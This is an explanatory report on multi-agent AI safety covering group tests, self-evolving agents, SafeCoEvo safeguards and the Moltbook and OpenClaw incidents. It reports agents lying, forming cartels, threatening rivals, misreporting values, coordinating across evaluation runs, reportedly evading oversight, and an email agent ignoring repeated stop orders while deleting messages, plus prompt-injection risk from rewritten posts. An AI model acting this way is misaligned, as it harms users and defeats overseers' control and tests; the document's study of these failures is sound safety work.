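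Another test measured the opposite weakness, trusting false reports. An agent had to make decisions, such as choosing a route, from the reports of four scouts, one of which sometimes lied. As that scout lied more often, Mythos 5's accuracy on routing decisions stayed near 85%, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%. Anthropic points out that a developer can't fix both weaknesses by making agents more or less trusting, because agents that doubt every report may ignore the one agent that has the decisive fact. A model tuned to pass one test may therefore do worse on the other, so a developer needs to run both after each change.

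Groups can also have abilities that tests of separate agents don't reveal. Anthropic let 45 agents search 15 open-source projects for security flaws, with a shared forum and peer review. Using Mythos Preview, the group found 266 flaws, while agents working separately found 21 on about a quarter of the computing budget. Roughly half of the group's finds were outside the directories that the separate agents were told to search. Within those directories, the two methods found about as many flaws for the same amount of text generated, so the group was not clearly more efficient. But only 12 flaws appeared on both lists, so the separate agents' results would have been a poor guide to what the group could find.

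A group's behavior also depends on its size and model version. In one test, swarms of 10 to 80 agents spent 12 hours trying to build a computer game. With Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, the share of proposed changes that reached the finished program fell steeply as swarms grew. The newer Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview got most of their changes accepted, but mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Sonnet 5 agents shared files and still merged their work. A result for ten agents running one model may therefore no longer hold once the developer adds agents or updates the model.

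### Fifteen risks in small simulations

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, cast a wider net. They built a separate simulation for each of 15 risks, fixed the rules and the definition of failure in advance, and repeated each condition a few times while changing one feature, such as the agents' instructions or who could talk to whom. These are some of their results:

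| Situation | Result |
|---|---|
| Three sellers set prices over ten rounds and may exchange messages | Prices climbed or stayed high in 1, 0 and 3 of 5 runs under three sets of instructions |
| Three agents queue for cheap computing time, and one that finishes can move another to the front | The first agent moved an ally ahead of a rival in 4 of 6 runs |
| One drone tells another what each target is worth | The first drone misreported values in all 8 runs, and 56% of values on average |
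| Three agents must cover three tasks, two of them badly paid | All 3 runs left a task undone |
| A senior doctor's agent recommends the wrong treatment | The group followed it in 0 of 10 runs, and in 10 of 10 when later agents read that the doctor was highly experienced |
| A packing agent loses points while it waits for a slower picking agent | Gemini 2.5 Flash abandoned its role in 9 of 10 runs, GPT-4o-mini in none |
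| Two agents try to pass a secret number through a censor | They failed in all 10 runs |

The doctor experiment shows that a test result may apply only narrowly. Adding one remark about experience to the instructions took the group from never making the error to always making it, even though the same instructions warned that authorities can be wrong. A developer who certified the first version and then added a friendly description of each agent's expertise would have unknowingly invalidated the certification.

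In the study, GPT-4o working alone always asked what the user meant by an ambiguous request, such as a trip to a city whose name several places share, but it never asked when it was part of a team of planning and booking agents. Huang and colleagues conclude that placing the model in a team suppresses its habit of asking. That conclusion needs more caution, because the planner received the user's request directly, before any other agent had acted, and still did not ask. Its assigned role may have caused the failure. If so, testing the planner alone in that role would have found it.

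The study's account of conformity also fits its data poorly. Ten agents advised a summarising agent on an invented news story, and in six of ten runs the summariser wrongly declared the story true. The study suggests that the summariser gave in to a false majority. Yet in four of those six runs, the advisers had judged the story fake more often than true. A developer who tried to fix the failure by protecting minority opinions would be addressing the wrong cause in those four runs.

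Small simulations seem more useful for comparing designs. In the queue for computing time, agents could move others forward for free, and two of them formed a lasting alliance that kept the third from finishing. When each move cost 80 dollars, the alliance was brief and fewer runs ended that way. In a negotiation among three agents with conflicting cultural norms, only one of three runs reached the agreed threshold for success, but all three did once the summarising agent also proposed compromises. A developer can act on such comparisons without knowing how often real agents would form alliances or reach deadlock.

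### What 300 clean runs prove

Tests find common failures quickly, but they need a great many runs to rule out rare ones. The $3/n$ rule of thumb used for the staged release of purchasing agents comes from a short calculation. If each run fails with probability $p$, and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no failure in $n$ runs is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 5%:

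$$(1-p)^n = 0.05$$

Taking logarithms gives $n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$. For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, and therefore

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After 300 clean runs, the failure rate could still be 1%, which would mean 100 failures a day if customers start 10,000 runs a day. The true number may well be lower, or even zero, but the developer can't tell from this test. To bring the upper bound down to one failure a day, the developer would need 30,000 clean runs. If each took four hours, as Anthropic's conflict episodes did, they would take 120,000 hours, or nearly 14 years if run one after another. A large company can run many at once, but it still has to pay for them all.

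For very small samples, the exact formula is better than the rule of thumb. It shows that finding no collusion in five runs is compatible with a true rate of 45%, and finding no secret message in ten runs is compatible with a rate of 26%, so these reassuring results prove little. The secret-message experiment also used only GPT-4o-mini, a small model that is old by 2026 standards.

In a test of group behavior, one trial is one run of the whole group. A thousand agents that trade with one another for a day provide one observation of how their market behaves, however many transactions they make. If the developer counts each agent as a separate trial, the sample will look a thousand times larger than it is.

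### Copies of one model

The rule also assumes that runs are independent, which is doubtful when every agent is a copy of the same model. In one of Anthropic's early experiments, 30 agents started work on a game at the same time, and each had to name its own line of development in the shared code. Eighteen chose the same name, "mvp-game-loop". In a writing workshop with no set subject, several agents in several runs gave their first story the same title. Agents in a repeated cooperation game all settled on the same strategy and betrayed one another at the same moment, which lowered everyone's score.

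Suppose the developer's 300 runs consist of 30 situations with ten repetitions each. Statisticians estimate how many independent observations such a sample is worth with the formula

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

where $m$ is the number of repetitions per situation and $\rho$ measures how alike the repetitions turn out, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. If $\rho$ is 0.5, the 300 runs are worth about 55, and the bound rises from 100 failures a day to about 550. If the copies always do the same thing in the same situation, the runs are worth only 30 and the bound is about 1,000 a day. A clean record gives no way to calculate $\rho$, because it contains no failures whose clustering the developer could measure.

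Test runs can also influence one another directly. Anderson notes in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that copies of Mythos 5 used public code repositories to coordinate across separate evaluation runs by the UK's AI Security Institute. When runs share an outside channel like this, testers can't treat them as independent trials.

After release, similar agents can all fail at once instead of at a steady rate. If runs fail independently 1% of the time, a service with 10,000 runs a day would have roughly 100 failures every day. If all the copies instead react to the same trigger, it might have none for 99 days and 10,000 on the hundredth. The average is the same, but 10,000 complaints in one day would overwhelm a help desk that can handle 100. Anderson thinks developers underestimate such correlated failures, and recommends monitoring agents with models from a different family,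 so that one trigger is less likely to affect both.

Similarity also helps testers. If copies behave alike, a test that includes the dangerous situation will probably reveal the failure within a few runs, as in the doctor experiment. The developer should therefore test many different situations before repeating any of them hundreds of times, but still has to think of the dangerous ones.

### Where the right test comes from

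Supporters of making systems safe before release can point out that researchers produced all these conflicts, cartels and traffic jams in experiments, without waiting for a real market to fail. The results differed between models and between sets of rules. A developer who had seen them would have good reason to limit the rate of requests and to decide in advance what happens when two agents receive conflicting instructions.

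Their opponents can reply that one of the most important questions came from real use. Anthropic based the experiment with three conflicting agents on behaviour it had already observed in deployment. In the laboratory, it could then repeat the conflict 120 times and compare models, which would have been hard with customers' software. In this case the two methods depended on each other, and a developer that allowed no real use might never have thought of the test.

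Anthropic also expects deployed agents to vary more than its test agents did, because they will have different histories and instructions, and many will come from other companies. This could make some failures milder, since agents that start at different times and follow different strategies are less likely to flood a queue together. But variety also means that agents will form groups nobody has tested. Five models can be combined into groups of three in 35 ways, and only five of those groups consist of a single model. Developers can't tell from the truces among three copies of Mythos 5 what happens when one Mythos 5 agent meets two Opus 4.6 agents that keep escalating. Anthropic still expects agents facing the same situation to behave more alike than people would, so developers can't count on variety to prevent simultaneous failures.

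A failed group test is therefore much stronger evidence than a passed one, because a pass covers only the models, situations and group size that were tested. A pass may justify the next step of a staged release, but it isn't enough to certify agents for general use in an open market.

### What developers publish

Developers usually describe their tests in a **system card**, a report published with a new model. Anderson, who works for the Cooperative AI Foundation, wrote in August 2026 that he knew of very few multi-agent tests in these cards. He named some basic tests of multi-agent ability in Anthropic's card for Opus 5, and Vending Bench Arena, a simulation in which agents run competing vending-machine businesses. He said there were no others. He named no developer other than Anthropic, and his count can't include cards published since. Companies may also run multi-agent tests that they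 don't report.

The vending-machine test shows that group tests can help developers find causes of bad behaviour that they can remove, as supporters of the precondition view hope. After Anthropic had trained Claude to stand up to hostile agents, Claude lied to others in the simulation, formed illegal cartels, threatened rivals and refused to pay refunds. Anthropic attributed this behaviour to the combination of that training and training specific to business tasks. When it left both out of the training of Opus 4.8, the behaviour disappeared.

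The repair may make Claude easier for other agents to exploit, since the training was meant to prevent that. Anderson expects more trade-offs of this kind as companies train agents to work in larger groups. Agents that defer to their peers may join in collusion, while agents that hold to their own task may fight over it or resist correction. He adds that tests of single agents might reveal some of the same bad behaviour, but can't show how a larger group would develop. With so few published results, a regulator who wanted to require group tests would have little basis for choosing which situations to test or setting a pass mark.

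## Does safety improve or erode as agents learn from one another?

Many agents keep learning from users and other agents after testing, and people who favour learning after release expect this to make the agents safer. But in *The Devil Behind Moltbook*, Wang, Li and colleagues argue that a society of agents must become less safe if it keeps improving itself while completely cut off from people. They offer a mathematical argument, experiments on two closed systems, and examples from Moltbook, a social network for agents.

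### A society that learns only from itself

The argument begins with a standard of safety. Imagine every text that an agent could produce, including its orders and messages. Wang and colleagues let $\pi^*(z)$ be the probability that text $z$ would have if agents behaved exactly as human standards of safety require. Nobody can write this **safety distribution** down, so it serves only as a point of reference. Nearly all its probability falls on a set of safe texts. If the agents' real outputs in round $t$ follow the distribution $P_t$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far they are from the standard:

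$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^* \,\|\, P_t) = \sum_z \pi^*(z) \log \frac{\pi^*(z)}{P_t(z)}$$

It is zero if the two distributions match, and it grows without limit as the agents stop producing something that the standard calls for.

In each round, the agents produce a pool of texts, which they may filter by their own criteria. The system draws $N$ texts from what remains, and every agent adjusts its parameters to make those texts as probable as possible. If $\Theta_t$ stands for the parameters of all the agents in round $t$, the society is **isolated** when

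$$P(\Theta_{t+1} \mid \Theta_t, \pi^*) = P(\Theta_{t+1} \mid \Theta_t)$$

The agents receive no corrections from reviewers, no complaints and no new human text. Someone who knows their present state therefore could not predict their next state any better by also knowing the human standard.

The next step uses the data processing inequality, a basic result of information theory. Mutual information, written $I$, measures how much we can find out about one thing by observing another. Processing can't add to it, just as a photocopy of a photocopy can't restore a detail that the first copy lost. For isolated agents, therefore,

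$$I(\pi^*; \Theta_{t+1}) \le I(\pi^*; \Theta_t)$$

The agents never hold more information about the human standard than they did at the start.

To show how they might come to hold less, suppose that purchasing agents ask a person before they buy a mill's last sacks of flour, and that such questions make up one in 1,000 of their outputs. If the system draws 1,000 texts for the next round, the chance that none of them is such a question is

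$$(1 - 0.001)^{1000} \approx 0.37$$

In those 37% of cases, the new training data contain nothing that would preserve the habit. Wang and colleagues assume that when neither a behaviour nor anything similar appears in the sample, its expected probability shrinks by a fixed fraction, apart from a small remainder, which makes it even more likely to be missing next time. They define **coverage** as the part of the safety distribution that the agents still produce with some minimum probability, and conclude that it shrinks as rare behaviours drop out. The lost probability goes either to unsafe texts or to safe texts that were already common, and in their account both raise the divergence.

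### What the inequality leaves open

Under the inequality, information about safety can't increase, but it can stay constant. Agents keep all of it if they never change, or if they learn but store an untouched copy of the original model. If the copy counts as part of the society's state, the society is still isolated, but its agents can be compared with the copy and reset when they drift too far. Wang and colleagues themselves recommend such checks and resets. In their version, agents keep whatever they have learned that passes the check, which weakens the possible objection that a reset interrupts continuous self-improvement. This remedy needs no contact with people, so it is hard to reconcile with the claim that isolation makes lasting safety impossible.

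The inequality also treats the human standard as a random variable. If the standard is fixed, both sides are zero and the inequality holds trivially. Otherwise, it requires a list of standards that people might have held and a probability for each, which Wang and colleagues don't supply. Treating the standard as uncertain is defensible, because nobody is sure what human standards require in every case. But the inequality then describes an average over possible standards, while the divergence measures distance from a single standard.

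Even with such a list, agents can have information about a rule without obeying it. Suppose a town tosses a coin to decide whether delivery robots must keep left or right. Robots that always take the wrong side carry complete information about the rule, since anyone can work it out by watching them. If they later forget the rule and choose sides at random, their information falls to zero, but their behaviour becomes safer because they now obey half the time.

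### Does the divergence have to rise?

The claim that divergence rises therefore depends on the assumption about missing behaviours. A trained model may well keep a habit that is absent from its latest data, and Wang and colleagues formally conclude only that isolated learning "typically" degrades safety.

A simpler model partly supports them. Suppose there is no filter and the agents learn to reproduce the exact proportions of each sample. The share of outputs in which they ask before buying the last sacks moves up and down at random, but stays at 0.001 on average. After ten rounds they have permanently stopped asking in about 84% of cases, and in the other 16% they ask about six times as often as they did at first. The divergence rises on average. But the same random drift also removes rare unsafe behaviours, such as ordering under a false name, and the average share of unsafe outputs doesn't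 change.

A filter can make even an isolated society of agents safer. Suppose 10% of outputs are unsafe, and the agents recognise and discard half of these before they train. Unsafe texts then make up 0.05/0.95, or 5.3%, of the training data, and 2.7% a round later if the filter works equally well. The agents achieve this without any outside information, by making better use of what they already knew. If the filter instead favours whatever completes a task fastest, safety may fall just as quickly.

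The measure can also be misleading. Suppose the standard for answering a harmful request is to refuse briefly half the time and refuse with an explanation the other half. One group of agents refuses briefly 99% of the time and with an explanation 1% of the time. Its divergence is 1.61, although it never helps anyone do harm. Another group gives each kind of refusal 45% of the time and carries out the request 10% of the time, yet its divergence is only 0.11. An increase in this measure may therefore mean that agents have become more dangerous, or only that their refusals have become less varied.

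We still can't assume that agents will stay safe when they learn only from one another, a more modest claim that Wang and colleagues also make. A developer who planned to train agents in a closed loop would need to measure their safety throughout training.

### Twenty rounds in a closed system

Wang and colleagues took such measurements on two systems whose agents all ran on Qwen3-8B, a small language model. In one system, a questioner agent wrote problems for a solver agent. The solver trained on them with reinforcement learning, and its results were then used to train the questioner. In the other, agents discussed a topic and stored a summary in memory for later use.

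Each system ran for 20 rounds. The researchers tested every version with 50 harmful requests from AdvBench, using an automated attack designed to break down a model's refusals. They also asked each one the 817 questions in TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods. In the questioner-and-solver system, the average harmfulness of answers rose from 3.6 to 4.1 on a 1-to-5 scale, more attacks succeeded, and truthfulness fell. In the memory system, resistance to attack declined more slowly but truthfulness fell more steeply, perhaps because the summaries passed on errors.

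These results fit the prediction, but they don't establish why safety declined. A score of 3.6 is already high, so the agents had little resistance to this attack before they began to learn. The experiment had no comparison group that learned the same way but received outside correction, so we can't tell how much of the decline isolation caused. It also didn't measure whether rare safe behaviours had dropped out of the samples. And the memory system adds text for the agents to consult, whereas the proof describes retraining.

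### How much outside material is enough?

The isolation condition fails once a person corrects the agents or fresh human text enters their training. The argument therefore applies far more to closed learning among agents than to supervised deployment, where people and agents learn from each other.

Research on **model collapse**, the decline of models that train repeatedly on their own output, suggests that systems need some outside data but need not learn from it alone. *When AI Reviews Its Own Code* (2026) summarises earlier experiments in which models trained repeatedly on only synthetic data permanently lost rare events, while those that also had enough human data avoided collapse. According to *Technohybridism* (2026), other researchers avoided it by adding synthetic data to the real data instead of replacing the real data. *A Theoretical Perspective* (2025) analyses transformers, the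 networks behind today's language models, when they learn from examples in their input. It proves that a constant share of real data is enough to make the process converge.

In the flour example, suppose people write 100 of the 1,000 texts in each round, and one in 1,000 of their texts shows someone asking before buying the last sacks. If the agents had lost this habit, it would reappear in the training data about once every ten rounds. A developer who knew the habit mattered could do much better by adding ten examples every round. But this research mostly measures the quality and variety of outputs, not safety, and *Stability and Diversity of Networked Self-Consuming Generative Ecosystems* (2026) points out that most of it concerns single models.

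Likewise, contact with people helps only if it provides information about safety. *Alignment Drift in Long-Term Human-LLM Interaction* (2026), a conceptual paper, describes how a system's answers may come to depend more on its history with a user and less on the current request, while the user finds it increasingly helpful. That user would have no reason to complain, so their feedback may not reveal the change.

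### Experience that teaches agents to act

Agents can become less safe even when everything they learn from is harmless. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that store notes on past tasks and consult them later, while the underlying model stays the same. After gathering experience on ordinary web and household tasks, agents built on all seven models carried out more harmful requests on all three benchmarks. On a set of harmful browser tasks, the share carried out rose from 37% to 50% for GPT-4o and from 17% to 23% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

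In a control experiment, Zhao and colleagues replaced the notes with general instructions of the same length. GPT-4o's rate was 38% with the instructions and 51% with notes it had gathered during use, so the content of the notes mattered, not their length. Notes on successful tasks explain how to complete a task but never when to refuse one, and consulting more of them made the agents less safe. Safety showed no sign of recovering in runs of up to 800 steps. When the researchers added notes on refusals, the agents became safer but completed fewer harmless tasks.

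The feedback these agents received from their surroundings concerned only their success at the task. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) shows how feedback from users can go wrong in the same way. In a simulation, a customer-service agent behaved stably for 50 rounds. It then granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and concluded that refunds earn high ratings. By round 60 its safety had collapsed. A developer who extrapolated from checks after each of the first 50 rounds would not have predicted this.

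Shao and colleagues also let a programming agent built on a large model, Qwen3-Coder-480B, draw lessons from three rounds of ordinary programming work. The share of requests for harmful code that it refused fell from 99.4% to 54.4%. A simple instruction to treat its memories as references and decide for itself raised the figure to 66.9%, still far below the original rate.

In one experiment, Shao and colleagues ran an automatic search for the best way to organise several calls to a model on programming tasks. The search settled on three independent attempts, followed by a step that combined them into one answer. The refusal rate on harmful requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. The researchers attribute this to the last step, which tended to pick the most detailed answer, because refusals contain little detail. Simple arithmetic gives a similar rate even if each attempt is as cautious as before.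 If each attempt independently refuses 36.3% of the time, and the group refuses only when all three do, it will refuse in $0.363^3$, or 4.8%, of cases.

Memory can also lose a safety rule, much as a sample loses a rare behaviour. When an agent shortens its notes to save space, it tends to keep what its current tasks need. *The Horizon Gap* (2026) warns that a safety constraint may disappear because it never comes up until the agent violates it. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) adds that later versions of the agent then have no record of the constraint, so somebody outside has to restore it. Another remedy that Wang and colleagues propose, making agents periodically forget their oldest memories, therefore calls for caution. The oldest memory may well be the instruction to ask before buying the last sacks. Keeping such rules outside the agent's editable memory would be safer.

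Conversation alone may be enough to change agents. In *Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics*, Djurdjevac Conrad, Pokutta and Schütte (2026) gave agents firm opinions on a contested policy and let them argue. In the five models tested without discussion, every agent kept to its side for 20 rounds. In discussion, GPT-4.1 agents stayed in separate camps, Claude Sonnet 5 agents partly did, and GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 agents abandoned them. The experiment shows that agents that are stable alone can change in discussion, depending on the model. Changing an opinion after an argument isn't a safety failure, though, and may be a sign of good sense.

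### Safeguards that learn during use

The best recent evidence that learning in use can improve safety comes from *SafeCoEvo* (Cheng, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a system that changes an agent's safeguards but not its model. The safeguards are a guard and a safety harness. The guard is a separate, smaller model that judges whether individual actions are safe. The harness contains general safety instructions, a memory of confirmed lessons, procedures for recurring risks, permissions, and rules for applying the guard's verdicts.

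After every task, the harness receives a record of what happened and a verdict on whether the outcome was safe and whether the agent completed the task. It can then revise any of its five parts, but the changes affect only later tasks. The guard learns more slowly. Cheng and colleagues retrained it after the first 512 tasks, using the individual actions it had judged. They penalised it more for letting an unsafe action through than for blocking a safe one, and added a training term that kept it close to its original version.

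The main test consisted of 1,024 tasks in a fixed order. In 404 of them, from Agent-SafetyBench, the agent could cause harm while doing its work. In the other 620, from Agent Security Bench, an attacker tried to use a tool to divert it. Without safeguards, an agent running on DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash had unsafe outcomes in 74.7% of the tasks. This fell to 24.1% with *SHE* (2026), an earlier harness that diagnoses its failures and edits itself, and to 14.0% with SafeCoEvo. The agent also completed more of its tasks with SafeCoEvo (76.1%) than with the earlier harness (63.9%). The comparison may somewhat overstate SafeCoEvo's advantage, since its designers had to adapt the earlier harness to a stream in which each task comes only once.

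Cheng and colleagues then froze the safeguards and tested them on 300 new tasks. The clearest comparison is with the same safeguards before they had learned anything.

| Tasks | Safeguards | Unsafe outcomes | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 tasks in sequence | Fixed | 28.4% | 43.8% |
| | Learning | 14.0% | 76.1% |
| 200 new tasks with an attacker | Fixed | 20% | 2% |
| | After learning | 0% | 88% |
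| 100 new tasks without an attacker | Fixed | 17% | 73% |
| | After learning | 23% | 68% |

Learning greatly improved safety against attackers. On new tasks without an attacker, the safeguards did slightly worse after learning than before. The difference of six tasks in 100 could be chance, and unsafe outcomes returned to the original 17% when the researchers retrained the guard on the whole sequence. Even then, learning had brought no improvement on these tasks. Perhaps attacks are similar enough that a lesson from one helps with the next, while accidents are more varied. If so, learning during use defends better against known kinds of manipulation than against the unexpected group behaviour that concerns both sides of this debate.

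### Does the lesson arrive only after the harm?

SafeCoEvo is designed to draw each lesson from a task after the task ends. In one example, an agent received a report of power cuts in the northern part of a city. It could see three numbered sectors but didn't know which was the northern one. Instead of asking, it guessed, sent out maintenance and restored power. The harness then turned the failure into a memory for later tasks.

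About 143 of the 1,024 tasks ended unsafely, compared with about 291 under fixed safeguards, so learning prevented roughly half of the unsafe outcomes. The rate fell from 19% in the first half of the tasks to about 9% in the second, after the researchers had retrained the guard. Nobody was harmed because this was a benchmark, but in real use the 97 unsafe outcomes in the first half would have affected people before the rate fell. That may be acceptable if each is a wrong flour order that the mill can refund, but not if one cuts off a hospital's electricity.

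The guard can learn some lessons without any harm being done, because a blocked attack is also informative. But in this design, it learns that it wrongly allowed an action only after the agent has acted. Learning also depends on reliable verdicts about outcomes. The benchmark in the experiment reported after every task whether the outcome was unsafe, but the school cook in the flour market might complain weeks later, to the wrong company, or not at all.

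SafeCoEvo's method allows a developer to reduce this harm by running it in a sandbox first, where the early mistakes affect simulated customers.

Each update to the safeguards also needs its own test. When Cheng and colleagues trained the guard on the same experience 15 times, the version after the thirteenth pass performed best on 200 validation tasks. Unsafe outcomes became more frequent after that, although the training scores still looked good, so a developer who automatically installed the latest version would have made the system less safe.

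### Agents that make one another safer

SafeCoEvo has one working agent, so it doesn't show what happens when several agents learn from one another. *Co-Evolution in Agentic Systems* (Zong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) surveys research in which at least two parts of a system adapt and keep changing the conditions for each other. Many of these methods aim to improve safety, some by training an attacker and a defender together. AdvEvo-MARL trains attackers against a team of agents that must resist them while doing their jobs. In WaltzRL, one agent criticises another's answers and earns a reward only if the next answer improves.

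*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) tests Self-RedTeam, a method in which a single model plays both attacker and defender. This produced attacks that were 17.8% more diverse than those from training against a fixed defender. The resulting models were also substantially more robust on 14 safety benchmarks than models trained on a fixed collection of attacks.

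This is the kind of training Jaques recommends, and it is a problem for any general claim that agents become less safe by learning from one another. Wang and colleagues could answer that Self-RedTeam isn't isolated, because a verifier scores each exchange by an outside standard. But a developer can build a fixed verifier into the system and then cut off all other outside input. Whether we call this society isolated is a matter of where we draw its boundary, but its safety depends on how well the verifier recognises harm. TriPlay-RL also trains the evaluator, along with the attacker and the defender. If the evaluator's judgement drifted, the other two could drift with it and still score well.

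In these methods, the designers also decide in advance what the agents compete over. The attacker and the defender exchange thousands of harmful requests, so the refusals that Wang and colleagues worry about are never rare in the training data. Purchasing agents that learn from one another in a market have no such attacker to train against. They copy whatever gets flour cheaply, and the selection pressures that Hammond and colleagues describe may favour agents that never stop to ask.

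### How far the findings reach

Neither the theory of inevitable decline nor the success of SafeCoEvo covers the case that matters most for deployment, in which many agents from different companies learn from one another and from people at the same time. In *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) reviewed 683 papers on agents that change through their own experience and on related systems. They think drift can occur when agents select updates for usefulness and overlook relevant constraints, but they explicitly don't claim that usefulness and safety must conflict. Their view fits the experiments better than a law of decline does, because safety fell where agents learned from task success and rose, at least against attackers, where they learned from safety verdicts.

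Chen and colleagues argue that an agent needs more than evidence of success at a task before it may reuse a lesson more widely. For example, it can be right to refund one customer but dangerous for the agent to turn that refund into a rule. Developers should therefore check what a lesson will be allowed to influence before the agent stores it, even if the lesson is harmless.

Their review also reveals a gap in the case for correcting problems after release. Most of the research deals with keeping bad material out or stopping its immediate effects. There is little evidence on whether developers can remove everything that grew out of a bad lesson, or whether agents remain safe once they start learning again. Chen and colleagues point out that one success proves an attack works, whereas a repair has to hold wherever the lesson might be used again.

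When agents learn from one another, an agent can relearn a behaviour that its developer has removed. Suppose one bakery's agent discovers that using false names gets it more flour, and the other nine agents copy the trick. Its developer finds the note that records the trick, deletes it and confirms that the agent has stopped. A week later, the agent observes that the others are doing well and learns the trick again. To know whether the repair had worked, the developer would have to trace the copies, persuade the other owners to delete theirs, and test the agents again after they had resumed learning from one another.

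## What happened when agent societies were opened to the public

In January 2026, AI agents began to meet in public in large numbers on Moltbook, a website where they could post messages and reply to one another while people watched. Its founder meant it for agents that run on OpenClaw, a free program that had spread quickly over the winter. By then, a much smaller project called the AI Village had let agents work on the open internet under observation for nine months.

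### OpenClaw

OpenClaw turns a language model into a personal assistant. It runs on the user's own device and connects to several messaging services (Simon Willison's weblog, 2026). Peter Steinberger, an independent developer, released it in November 2025, according to BestHub's *When No One Orders It*.

The program keeps its long-term memory in plain text files. According to *Agents Unleashed*, USER.md describes the user, SOUL.md sets the rules for the agent's behaviour, and HEARTBEAT.md specifies when and how the agent should connect to other applications. Both the user and the agent can edit these files. Users can also add "skills", bundles of instructions and scripts that people share on a public site called ClawHub. Willison warned early on that a skill could steal its user's cryptocurrency.

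Many owners set up OpenClaw carelessly. The security researcher Jameson O'Reilly told Krebs on Security (2026) that a quick search had turned up hundreds of OpenClaw servers exposed online. An intruder could read months of private messages on these servers and change what the agent showed its owner.

### Moltbook at its launch

Matt Schlicht created Moltbook as a place for AI "to hang out", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Vibe-Coded Moltbook Exposes User Data, API Keys and More*. It opened on 28 January 2026, according to AI CERTs' *Wiz Reveals Moltbook Database Security Breach, 1.5M Keys Exposed*. Users signed up an agent by telling it to read and follow an instruction file on the site. The agent could then post, comment, vote on other posts and build a reputation. Schlicht said publicly that he had written none of the code himself and had left it to an AI system.

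Three days later, researchers at the security company Wiz examined the site. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* reports that Moltbook had 1.5 million registered agents but only about 17,000 human owners, or about 88 agents per owner. Moltbook gave each new agent a verification code and a token that a person could use to claim it. But it had no limit on how fast anyone could register agents and no way to check that an "agent" was an AI system. Neowin reports that more than 400,000 accounts were created through this gap. If the 1.5 million included them, they made up over a quarter of the registered agents.

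The worst fault was in the database. The code that every visitor's browser downloaded contained a key to it. That is normal for this type of database, which relies on a second set of rules to determine which records each visitor may read or change. Moltbook had left those rules out, so anyone who found the key could read:

- the login tokens of all 1.5 million agents, which would let an intruder post as any of them
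- about 35,000 email addresses
- 4,060 private conversations between agents, some of which contained passwords to other services, including keys to paid OpenAI accounts

An intruder could also rewrite any post on the site. This was more dangerous than on an ordinary forum because thousands of agents read Moltbook, and an agent may mistake text it reads for an instruction. A single altered post could have steered many people's assistants at once. Wiz changed one post to confirm that posts could be rewritten, and doesn't report that anyone had used the flaw for an attack.

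### Three hours of repairs

Wiz contacted Moltbook at 21:48 UTC on 31 January and described the fault 18 minutes later. By 23:29, Moltbook had closed the tables that held the agents' tokens and the owners' details, and by 00:13 it had also closed access to the private messages. At 00:31 Wiz found that it could still edit posts, and Moltbook fixed this in 13 minutes. Wiz then found another exposed table, which held the addresses of about 29,000 people who had signed up for a future product. Moltbook closed the last gap at 01:00, just under three hours after Wiz first described the fault.

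The repair was quick because one operator controlled the whole database and the researchers told him exactly what was wrong. But it couldn't undo the exposure, which may have lasted since the launch. O'Reilly had found the same fault independently, so other people may have found it too. Anyone who copied the data still has it. Anyone whose agent had put an OpenAI key in a private message had to cancel that key with OpenAI, because Moltbook couldn't make it secret again.

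Moltbook kept growing after the breach. *Agents of Chaos*, a study of how agents fail under stress, reports 2.6 million registered agents in the first weeks. That number is a poor guide to how many agents were active, and it is no more reliable than the checks on registration. Sheth and colleagues cite research that found the behaviour of Moltbook's agents drifting over time and responding to incentives.

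### Who wrote the posts?

Moltbook became famous for posts in which agents seemed to found a religion, complain about their owners and discuss how to talk in private. A person could write a post and submit it under an agent's name with one simple command, or tell an agent what to write. An agent could also write a post by itself, on a schedule, after reading other agents' posts. Readers had no way to tell which of these had produced a given post.

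Wiz concluded that Moltbook was "largely humans operating fleets of bots", and Fortune (2026) repeated the judgement. The number of owners supports the claim that people ran fleets, but it doesn't show how much they wrote themselves, since an agent in a fleet of 88 can still compose its own messages. The share of posts that agents wrote unprompted is therefore unknown.

This weakens several arguments that use Moltbook as evidence, including Wang and colleagues' use of it to illustrate declining safety. It weakens optimistic arguments just as much. In *AI Without a Leash (2 of 3)*, Dasey writes that agents on the site reported its bugs faster than human moderators could, but also that they set up encrypted channels and evaded human oversight. He gives no source for either claim and concedes that some of the agents were sockpuppets for their owners.

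### The deleted emails

The best-documented failure of an OpenClaw agent happened to Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta. She described it on X in February 2026, and Willison reproduced her posts and described her screenshots. She had asked the agent to check her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, but to do nothing until she told it to. It began deleting messages in bulk instead. At 6:00 she asked what it was doing, and over the next three minutes she told it three times to stop, finally in capital letters, but it carried on. She couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the computer.

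Yue blamed the size of her inbox. A language model can work with only a limited amount of text at once, so OpenClaw replaces a long history with a summary, a step called **compaction**. She concluded that her instruction to wait was lost in this step. Fortune (2026) reports that her agent had handled a small test inbox without trouble for weeks, and she called the episode a "rookie mistake".

Her account is first-hand, comes from a named expert and includes screenshots of the exchange, so there is little reason to doubt that the agent ignored her. The extent of the damage is less certain. Fortune wrote that she had lost her entire inbox, while AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* says only that the agent reportedly tried to delete her emails. "Entire" is probably too strong, because one command in the screenshots excluded recent messages and a list of messages to keep. The explanation for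 the failure is also her own. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she had earlier removed every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find, and she wrote that she might have missed one.

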